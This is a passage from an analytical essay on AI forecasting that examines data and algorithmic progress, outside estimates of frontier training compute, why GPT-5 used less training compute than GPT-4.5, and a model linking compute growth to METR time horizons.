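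Counting the benefit of better data therefore means relying on task benchmarks again, because loss on a fixed dataset misses most of it. A coauthor of Gundlach's made a related point in the comments on the forum linkpost of *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, replying to a reader who took Gundlach's paper as support for Millidge. The coauthor said that the paper is about loss, and that it doesn't claim to show what drives capabilities more broadly or that data fills the remaining gap.

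#### Data gains can shrink with scale

Gains from data may also depend on compute, but in the opposite direction. For *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The strictest kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on each version, going over the same text many times, and measured loss on three other datasets.

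Unfiltered text gave the worst results when compute was low. In models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave better results than text from any of the five filters, and it overtook them sooner in larger models. Models of that size even improved when the researchers added documents whose words they had shuffled into random order. Low-quality text wastes a small model's capacity, but a large model seems able to separate that text from the rest and learn whatever information it contains.

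If that pattern holds, Patel and Han's 12× gain would be smaller in a frontier run, as they say, but it is unlikely to disappear soon. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240-trillion-token archive would become better than filtering it at about 10³⁰ FLOP, thousands of times more than the largest runs of 2025. Their result also applies only to filtering out text, not to writing new material, on which developers now spend billions of dollars.

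For a forecaster, the main difference is that developers can buy better data without a larger training run. Epoch AI's essay notes that models improved over the year before its publication with little growth in training compute, and says that data explains this better than scale-dependent algorithms do. Millidge was more pessimistic and lengthened his timelines slightly, because a system that needs experts to cover each skill by hand seems unable to learn for itself. One reply to the linkpost was that companies could keep identifying missing skills and building data for them until they had automated most jobs, whether or not anyone called the result general intelligence.

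### Distillation and the teacher's compute

Synthetic data often comes from a larger model, so part of the gain from data is distillation, and the count leaves out the larger model's training compute. Suppose an old model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a developer uses it to write training data for a new model that matches it with 10²⁴ FLOP. A researcher who counts only the new model's training will record a tenfold gain. Including the old model's training brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the old model took alone.

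Ho is not sure that distillation explains enough of the measured progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress. He also thinks distillation probably matters less at the frontier, though he suspects OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

In the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a commenter argued that distillation is a single invention and so gives a single jump rather than gains year after year. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, replied that a better teacher model allows a smaller student model. If Claude Opus 3.5 can be distilled into a 100-billion-parameter model of a certain quality, Opus 4.5 might yield an equally good one with 40 billion. If he is right, small models will keep improving as long as large ones do. The gains would then depend on continued spending on frontier models, much as the Transformer's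 advantage over the LSTM depends on larger training runs.

### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes tried to cover all these sources in one account. He says he has no experience training language models, and he revised the post heavily after criticism, but it is still the most useful attempt to distinguish the sources.

Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, beyond the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved efficiency by less than 10× in total, or about 30% a year. One critic listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including an optimiser called Muon that may be worth 2× by itself. One of Gundlach's coauthors replied that the techniques came after mid-2023, when the study ends. Byrnes had first guessed 3–5× and raised it to 10× partly in response.

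Byrnes then sets aside techniques that let models handle long texts, which he thinks are important but can't quantify, and changes such as reasoning and human feedback, which he doesn't think an efficiency multiplier describes well. He treats better data as a separate category. The last category is engineering for particular hardware, where he sees a risk of counting the same progress twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their rated speed. It buys many more, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40% until its engineers restore it to 60%. The company might call that a 1.5× efficiency gain, but an outside estimate of its training compute, which assumes normal utilisation, already includes that gain. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei's figure of 4× a year includes a good deal of this kind of gain.

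As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat costs $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier, a roughly 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests that this could be 6× from cheaper hardware, 2.5× from hardware-specific engineering, 5× from better learning algorithms and 8× from better data. The split is a guess, and he chose numbers that multiply to the right total. Patel and Han later measured 3.7× for model recipes and 12.0× for data, which are not far from his guesses for algorithms and data.

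Those two factors multiply to 40× over seven years, or 1.7× a year, which is close to Patel and Han's 1.57× and far below Ho's best guess of 10×. Nanochat and Patel and Han's models are tiny by current standards, so the comparisons would miss most of any gain that appears only in large runs. Neither comparison includes reasoning models, and inflated benchmark scores could also account for part of the difference. Separating these explanations would require repeating the experiments with several orders of magnitude more compute, which probably only the leading developers can afford.

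## Training compute estimates and the case of GPT-5

Training compute is supposed to be the easy half of effective compute to measure, and it is when researchers run the training themselves, as in experiments like Gundlach's or Patel and Han's. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose how much compute they use to train their best models, so outsiders have to estimate it from leaks, satellite images, remarks about cost and, in some cases, benchmark scores.

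### How outsiders estimate a training run

With the model's size and the amount of training data, estimators can apply the rule described earlier. If a developer keeps those numbers secret, they can work from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × running time × rated speed × utilisation

The AI news site Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At the A100's rated speed, that comes to about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the training used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about a third of their rated speed.

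Sometimes the only evidence of a training run's compute is its cost. Denain and Wu convert between the two by assuming a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and, for pre-training, utilisation of 15% to 35%. For example, a $40 million run at $2 per chip-hour would use 20 million chip-hours. A chip rated at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and running at 25% of that speed performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so the run would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Across Denain and Wu's ranges, the highest estimate for the same cost is almost five times the lowest.

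When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows, and finds the compute that corresponds to the model's score. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

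Epoch AI rates its confidence in each estimate. These examples come from its list of 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025.

| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Parameters and training data | High-precision |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, hardware and public statements | High-precision |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Hardware and training time | Low-precision |
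| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Anthropic's comments on cost | Low-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with other models | Speculative |

None of the nine high-precision entries on the full list is a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably took 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It reasons that Opus 4 is larger and might be on the scale of GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, which gives a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute grows 5× a year, going from the low end of that range to the high end takes about ten months.

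The estimates from benchmark scores are a bigger problem. They are scores converted into FLOP, so they depend on the same benchmarks that are in doubt. They also can't be used to measure algorithmic efficiency, because the conversion assumes a level of efficiency. Epoch AI doesn't apply the method to reasoning models, whose training compute may relate to scores differently.

Estimates of compute converted from benchmark scores can be far off, as the one for GPT-4.5 shows. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and ran for 90 to 165 days. If those chips ran at a third of their rated speed, training used between 1.0 × 10²⁶ and 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate from benchmark scores is below that entire range. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and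 if it scored poorly for its size, inferring compute from its scores would give too low a figure.

### What the 5× trend describes

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×. An older Epoch AI analysis recommended 4× to 5×, so the figure has been fairly stable. The 4× to 6× interval still matters for a long forecast, since three years of growth would multiply compute by 64 at the low end and 216 at the high end.

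As of September 2026, the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is hardly more than the compute used for Grok 3, released in February 2025, the first model that Epoch AI put above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run had continued to grow 5× a year after Grok 3, it would have reached about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, twelve times the compute used for Grok 4.

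Either developers stopped making their largest training runs much larger, or outsiders stopped finding out about the larger runs. Secrecy explains at least part of the gap. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked the public record for 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed model from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had an estimate. The sample is incomplete, but it covers many of the models that forecasters care about.

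Costa also found that only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. METR had not measured any of the open-weight systems in the sample, which are the ones with good compute data. Any curve linking training compute to time horizon must therefore be fitted to those seven points, all from before 2026. Costa warns against treating the missing figures as random, because disclosure depends on the developer and the year.

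The 5× figure describes growth up to about the middle of 2025, so using it for 2026 is already an extrapolation. A long average also responds slowly when growth stalls. According to Epoch AI, the training compute trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, which takes 5.7 years at 5× a year. After another year with no growth, the average would fall only to about 4× a year, the bottom of the published interval.

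Other forecasts from the same data are hard to check for the same reason. Epoch AI extrapolated from its counts of notable models that about 30 would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027. That date is close, but nobody can count them accurately while developers keep their compute figures secret.

The largest models aren't always the best ones. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Models such as Llama 4 Behemoth used more but didn't clearly beat their rivals. Growth of 5× a year would have increased training compute 56-fold over the same period.

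### Chips, power and spending

Chips and buildings are harder to hide than training runs. Chipmakers report their sales, satellites photograph data centres, and developers tell investors how much electrical power they have.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips.

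Developers have had the computing capacity for larger training runs for some time. Jaeho Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data center in December 2025 could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month. That is over 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP per month, nearly as much as Grok 4's entire training used.

Capacity figures for individual developers are more relevant to forecasts than worldwide sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, or about 4× a year.

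The estimate starts from OpenAI's statement that its power capacity rose from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. To convert power into computation, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales with a short delay. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the power draw of an installed H100 as about 1,450 watts, so a gigawatt runs about 690,000 of them. A newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.53 H100s, so a gigawatt of GB200s matches about 1.2 million H100s. This is why OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electricity supply.

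Epoch AI checked the power-based estimates against OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. For the end of 2025, the spending method gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.74 million from power. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, compared with 384,000 from power. The intervals overlap, but OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5× in 2025 by the power method and 3.2× by the spending method.

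The evidence on Anthropic is weaker, because the main source for its power capacity is a leaked memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. The memo put Anthropic at about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, while Anthropic's reported cloud spending for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Fast growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the difference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists more recent figures, which show compute spending growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

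None of these series measures training compute. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute and $1.8 billion on serving users. In 2025, it split its compute roughly equally between the two. Applied to total spending, that split implies that about two-thirds of the increase from 2024 to 2025 went to serving users. A forecaster who treats total compute as the driver of better models is therefore counting a lot of the compute used to serve customers as research.

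### Why GPT-5 used less

Before 2025, OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number GPT model. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI shifted its effort to post-training. Post-training had made up only about 1% of training compute until around September 2024, when researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models and made it worth expanding. Tripling post-training compute then helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it took far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small.

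By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new methods let developers cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. A developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

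This explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 to get an even better one. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. During this kind of post-training, the model works through many practice tasks, which is slow and expensive with a large model, and developers need experiments and new training data to make the training work. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

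OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. OpenAI would have had to commit about half its chips for three months while it also needed them for experiments and customers. Josh You said this "would be pretty irresponsible".

OpenAI's research compute probably still rose. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on research and training compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. The 2024 figure assumes that OpenAI spread some of its research costs over two years. If it spread them over four, the 2024 total was $7 billion and the increase was less than 30%. The figures also cover the whole company, which was building video models among other things, so they don't isolate the cost of developing GPT-5.

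#### Evidence from OpenAI's loss figures

Epoch AI had no figures from OpenAI when it reached its conclusion. In November 2026, OpenAI released some relevant ones in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It charts how well each model since GPT-3.5, after pre-training, predicts held-out text, mainly from OpenAI's own codebase. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as validation loss, and it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4.

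In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 did much better than either and scored about the same as GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. This fits Epoch AI's account well. Pre-training methods presumably improved after 2023, so if GPT-5's loss was still near GPT-4's, its pre-training run must have been fairly modest.

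The chart has weaknesses. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could affect the comparison if the company didn't correct for it, and the held-out dataset is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects the chart's shape is a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

Estimating GPT-5's training compute from benchmark scores would have hidden the break in the compute trend, because GPT-5 scores far higher than GPT-4.5 and its compute estimate would have been higher too.

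### GPT-6 and the other models of 2026

Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training compute within eight months, and developers could then no longer expand it without adding substantially to the total. They would then have a reason to enlarge the whole run again, and OpenAI would have many more chips for it.

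OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has not published its training compute. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on about 100,000 GPUs in Abilene, Texas, for 90 to 120 days. The article's cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion isn't separate evidence, because it is the same chip count and duration multiplied by a rental price.

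These details allow a rough estimate. If the chips were GB200s, used the same numerical precision as in the earlier examples and ran at a third of their rated speed, the run took 6.5 to 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would exceed Grok 4's total and even the highest hardware-based figure for GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI's prediction would be right. But Denain and Wu assume utilisation of only 5% to 20% during reinforcement learning. At 10% utilisation throughout the run, the total would be 1.9 to 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-4.5 might have used more. The prediction is probably correct, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

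Even the higher estimate is below the trend. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would have led to about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, around four or five times that estimate. The estimate does fit You's comment to Transformer in 2025 that he expected nobody to do a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Infobae reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expects OpenAI's next run to use 400,000 GPUs, but it gives no date for the run.

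OpenAI's loss figures suggest that pre-training started to improve quickly again in 2026. Mowshowitz finds little change up to GPT-5.2 and then a very large improvement by GPT-6.2. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing some of the research. It doesn't say how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods, a breakdown needed to estimate effective compute.

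Training compute figures are becoming harder to find. For other leading models of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, there isn't even a chip count from which to estimate compute. Loss, however, is becoming easier to compare between companies. Microsoft has reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's dataset, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

### A change that training compute did not predict

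Benchmark scores show a very different trend over the same years. As noted earlier, the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, against 6 for non-reasoning models. On this index, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 in February 2025, a rise of about 6 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150.0 just over five months later, a gain of 12.4 points that would have taken about two years at the earlier rate.

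The comparison with GPT-4.5 makes GPT-5 look a little better than it should, because GPT-4.5 was already behind OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that had reached 142.7 in December 2024. From o1 to GPT-5, the frontier rose about 11 points a year.

Suppose that in early 2024 a forecaster had known future training compute growth perfectly and converted it into ECI points with a fixed rule. Under the scaling in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, ten times the compute adds about 9 points. An extra 8 points a year would have required compute growth to rise from 5× to about 36× a year. Compute growth for the best models actually slowed, so better compute data would have made this forecast worse. By the same rule, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 would have required a training run about 20 times larger, but OpenAI used a smaller one.

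Tracking loss would not have helped either, because OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while the ECI rose 27 points. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

The change in slope may be partly due to the benchmarks themselves. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. In those three, reasoning models showed a one-off jump and also improved two to three times faster than other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML V2, rose in a straight line throughout. Epoch AI suggests that this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code, which gives them less chance to benefit from extra computation. It also says that several other curves fit the data well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

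Epoch AI can't tell which change caused the acceleration. Within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, and models began writing out their reasoning and using more compute for each answer. Only the added reinforcement learning counts toward training compute.

### Choosing the input afterwards

Supporters of input-based forecasts can reply that forecasts should count the research compute behind new methods, or perhaps all of a developer's compute, instead of the final training run. Both were still growing when OpenAI trained GPT-5. This reply plausibly explains how OpenAI could improve its models without a larger run.

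Compute growth explains the timing less well. The ECI's slope more than doubled in the autumn of 2024, but OpenAI's total capacity grew steadily, about 3.7× in 2024 and 4.5× in 2025 by the power method. With a fixed conversion rule, steady growth in compute does not explain a sudden break. The 2023 surge in chip sales does not explain it well either, even allowing a year for the surge to take effect. Growth in sales then slowed to 2.5× a year, so progress should have slowed by 2025 or 2026, but the ECI continued to rise at 14 points a year.

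A forecaster also has a lot of inputs to pick from.

| Input | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5× a year, then almost none | 2020 to early 2025, then to September 2026 |
| Training compute of most state-of-the-art models | Under 1.6× a year | March 2023 to September 2025 |
| OpenAI's spending on research and training compute | 1.8× | 2024 to 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | Since 2024 |
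| OpenAI's total compute spending | 3× a year | Up to 2026 |
| Anthropic's total compute spending | 4× a year | Up to 2026 |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity | About 4× a year | End of 2023 to end of 2025 |

With this much choice of inputs and time lags, someone can find an input to match almost any change in capability after it has happened. Effective compute has the same weakness. If a model improves while its training compute falls, the formula counts the improvement as a jump in algorithmic efficiency, so the claim that compute drives AI progress is unfalsifiable in that form.

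The claim becomes testable if the forecaster names the input, the lag and the conversion rule in advance. Epoch AI partly met this standard with its prediction about GPT-6, naming the quantity and the models a year beforehand. But the prediction was about compute, not what GPT-6 would be able to do.

Comparing developers is a rough way to test the reply. If total compute is the right input, the companies with the most of it should generally have the best models some months later. This table lists Epoch AI's capacity estimates for December 2025 and each company's highest ECI score by the end of July 2026.

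| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval | Highest ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 154.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 162.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 154.3 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 153.9 |

The two orderings are similar, but the sizes of the gaps don't match. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic, yet its best model scored about 8 points lower, which is nearly seven months of progress at the recent rate. SpaceXAI's median estimated capacity was well under half of Google DeepMind's, but its best model scored less than a point lower. Total compute appears to be a loose guide to which developer will have the best model, though five companies are too few to settle this, especially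 when the intervals are so wide and the totals include compute for serving users.

Research compute might be a better input for forecasts, and it has the strongest theoretical case, but it is one of the hardest inputs to observe. Outsiders have reasonable estimates of how compute is split between research and serving users for only a few companies and years.

### Two forecasters check their own predictions

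Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report was about right on the growth of training compute but underestimated the pace of algorithmic progress. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best model would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The best measurement at the time was about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her estimate because recent progress might have been faster than the trend.

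Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the true horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The interval around the 12-hour estimate was wide, so she didn't take it literally. She relied more on Opus 4.6's success, at least some of the time, on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and on agents that had built a web browser and a C compiler from precise instructions.

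Cotra also gives a reason why the horizon could soon rise very quickly. People can split most projects that take months into pieces that take days or weeks. If AI agents become reliable on 80-hour tasks, and other agents can divide and track the work, together they might handle much longer projects without getting better at single tasks. She doubts that this will work completely, because splitting up a large project well is itself a long task.

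METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it had in January, so it can't use that suite to fully score her original forecast.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the AI forecasting writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed an article he had published in March 2025 and the forecasts he made that August for a panel called LEAP. He had predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% a year before that.

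Training for the tests could explain some of the surprise in those benchmark scores, but it can't explain two other results that came sooner than forecasters expected. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, by December 2027. By his account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

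Not everything beat expectations. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may be too high, and he was right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. His forecast of a 6-hour METR horizon at 80% success seems on track. Most of the panel expected 3 hours, which models reached in April. By his account, events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario, the most aggressive well-known forecast.

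Todd's 2025 article argued that pre-training, reinforcement learning, extra compute for each answer and better software around the models would all continue to deliver gains through 2028. So far they have, but results have improved faster than he forecast. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend of the previous few months would last, so he often forecast halfway between that trend and the slower one. Relying on training compute would have moved his forecasts closer to the slower trend, because the best models of early 2025 were trained with little more compute than GPT-4.

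## Forecasting what a slowdown in compute would do

METR's time horizon and the compute that developers use for research both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. Anyone who extends the horizon trend therefore assumes that compute will keep growing at the same pace. In a November 2025 model by Whitfill and colleagues, a slowdown in compute growth slows the growth of the horizon by the same proportion. Under OpenAI's spending plans at the time, some milestones would arrive years later than if the trend continued.

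### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model starts from the equation given earlier, in which the 50% time horizon, Y, is a function of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

A second equation describes how researchers improve algorithmic efficiency:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

Here X is experimental compute, the research compute not used for final training runs. Economists use equations of this form to describe how research produces new ideas. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding further improvements rises faster as methods improve.

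Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to X^λ/A^β. If experimental compute grows quickly and efficiency lags behind, this ratio rises and efficiency growth speeds up. If efficiency gets ahead, the ratio falls and efficiency growth slows. The rate settles where the top and bottom of the ratio grow equally fast, which gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of X

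Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, with compute growing as fast as it has, half of any gap from this steady rate closes within months. They then assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, and substitute the result into the differentiated form of the first equation:

growth of Y = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

If the elasticity is constant, everything before the last term is a fixed number, so horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Halving compute growth would lengthen a 7-month doubling time to 14 months. Growth rates here are measured on a log scale, so half of 5× a year is about 2.2× a year.

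Whitfill and colleagues estimate the elasticity at 0.454 and take λ/β to be 0.95, based on earlier work on OpenAI. With those values, horizon growth is about 0.89 times compute growth, so a 7-month doubling time for the horizon corresponds to research compute growing 3.8× a year.

Much of the predicted slowdown comes from the second equation. The table compares their model with one in which efficiency grows 3.5× a year regardless of how compute changes. They infer that rate from their data.

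| Growth in research compute | Doubling time if efficiency follows compute | Doubling time if efficiency grows 3.5× a year regardless |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8× a year | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2.5× a year | 10 months | 8 months |
| 2× a year | 14 months | 9 months |
| 1.5× a year | 23 months | 11 months |
| None | Growth fades towards zero | 14 months |

If algorithmic efficiency didn't depend on compute, halting compute growth would slow progress no more than halving it does in their model. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments give a separate reason to expect some dependence, because the Transformer saved more compute in larger training runs. However, the experiments didn't measure how much experimental compute speeds up the search for new methods.

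The 3.5× estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×. It also comes from METR's time horizons, so it can't be used to check them.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

A constant elasticity means that the horizon is a power law in effective compute. Plotting the horizon against training compute on log scales should then give a straight line for models built with the same methods, and other methods should give lines with the same slope.

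Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes built with nearly the same recipe. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. For Qwen, they converted scores on other benchmarks into horizons. They then fitted a single slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained most of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906, where 1 is a perfect fit).

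The line levelled off for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the smaller models had much more data per parameter than the biggest one. That ratio has probably varied less among the models METR has tested. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to calculate the least compute that could have reached each model's loss, and plotted that instead. R² rose to 0.949, but some of the levelling off remained.

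They don't consider the result decisive, because it covers only two families and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The test also holds methods fixed, so it bears on the first equation and, even with more families, couldn't show whether experimental compute is what makes methods improve.

### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plans

For the forecast, Whitfill and colleagues rearrange the proportionality:

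future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

They studied only OpenAI, the company with the most data on both quantities. They estimated its past research compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, which meant guessing which chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them. For the future, they used OpenAI's own spending projection up to 2030, as *The Information* reported it in September 2025, and assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at the historical rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

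With the slowdown, models reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach the same milestone seven years later than the trend suggests, because the 80% horizon is shorter and has further to grow when the slowdown starts. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason. According to METR's January 2026 note on the metric's limits, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and the forecasting model would presumably give an even longer delay for those.

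Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which the elasticity falls as compute grows, which fits the levelling off in their data slightly better. In that version, AI reaches 50% reliability on week-long tasks seven years late instead of two. They describe the whole scenario as mainly illustrative.

#### Still a benchmark forecast

Only the last term of that formula comes from compute. The starting point and the past growth rate come from METR's time horizon, so the disputes about the horizon's level, slope and relevance to real work also apply to the forecast.

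Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, which was reported after the paper came out, METR's trend reaches month-long tasks between mid-2027 and early 2028, roughly when the compute slowdown was projected to begin. This removes most of the four-year delay, even though the compute projection hasn't changed. If the 12-hour figure is much too high, some of the delay comes back. A forecaster who distrusts METR's trend can use this model to adjust the trend for slower compute growth, but the resulting forecast will still depend on it.

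### A simpler regression

The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots METR's time horizons directly against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ten times more compute goes with tasks about five times longer. The fit is fairly loose, with an R² of 0.73, and release date predicts the horizon better than compute does, which surprised the post's author.

The title includes "kind of" because the regression mixes the effects of compute and efficiency. Qwen2 72B used about as much training compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon. A regression on compute alone attributes the benefit of better methods to compute.

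Whitfill and colleagues' figures indicate the rough size of this problem. With methods held fixed, an elasticity of 0.454 means that the tasks models can complete become 2.8 times as long for each tenfold increase in training compute. If all research compute grows tenfold and efficiency follows, they become about 7.7 times as long. The post's factor of five is between the two. For four GPT models alone, the post finds a factor of 3.2 and a much better fit, though four data points are weak evidence.

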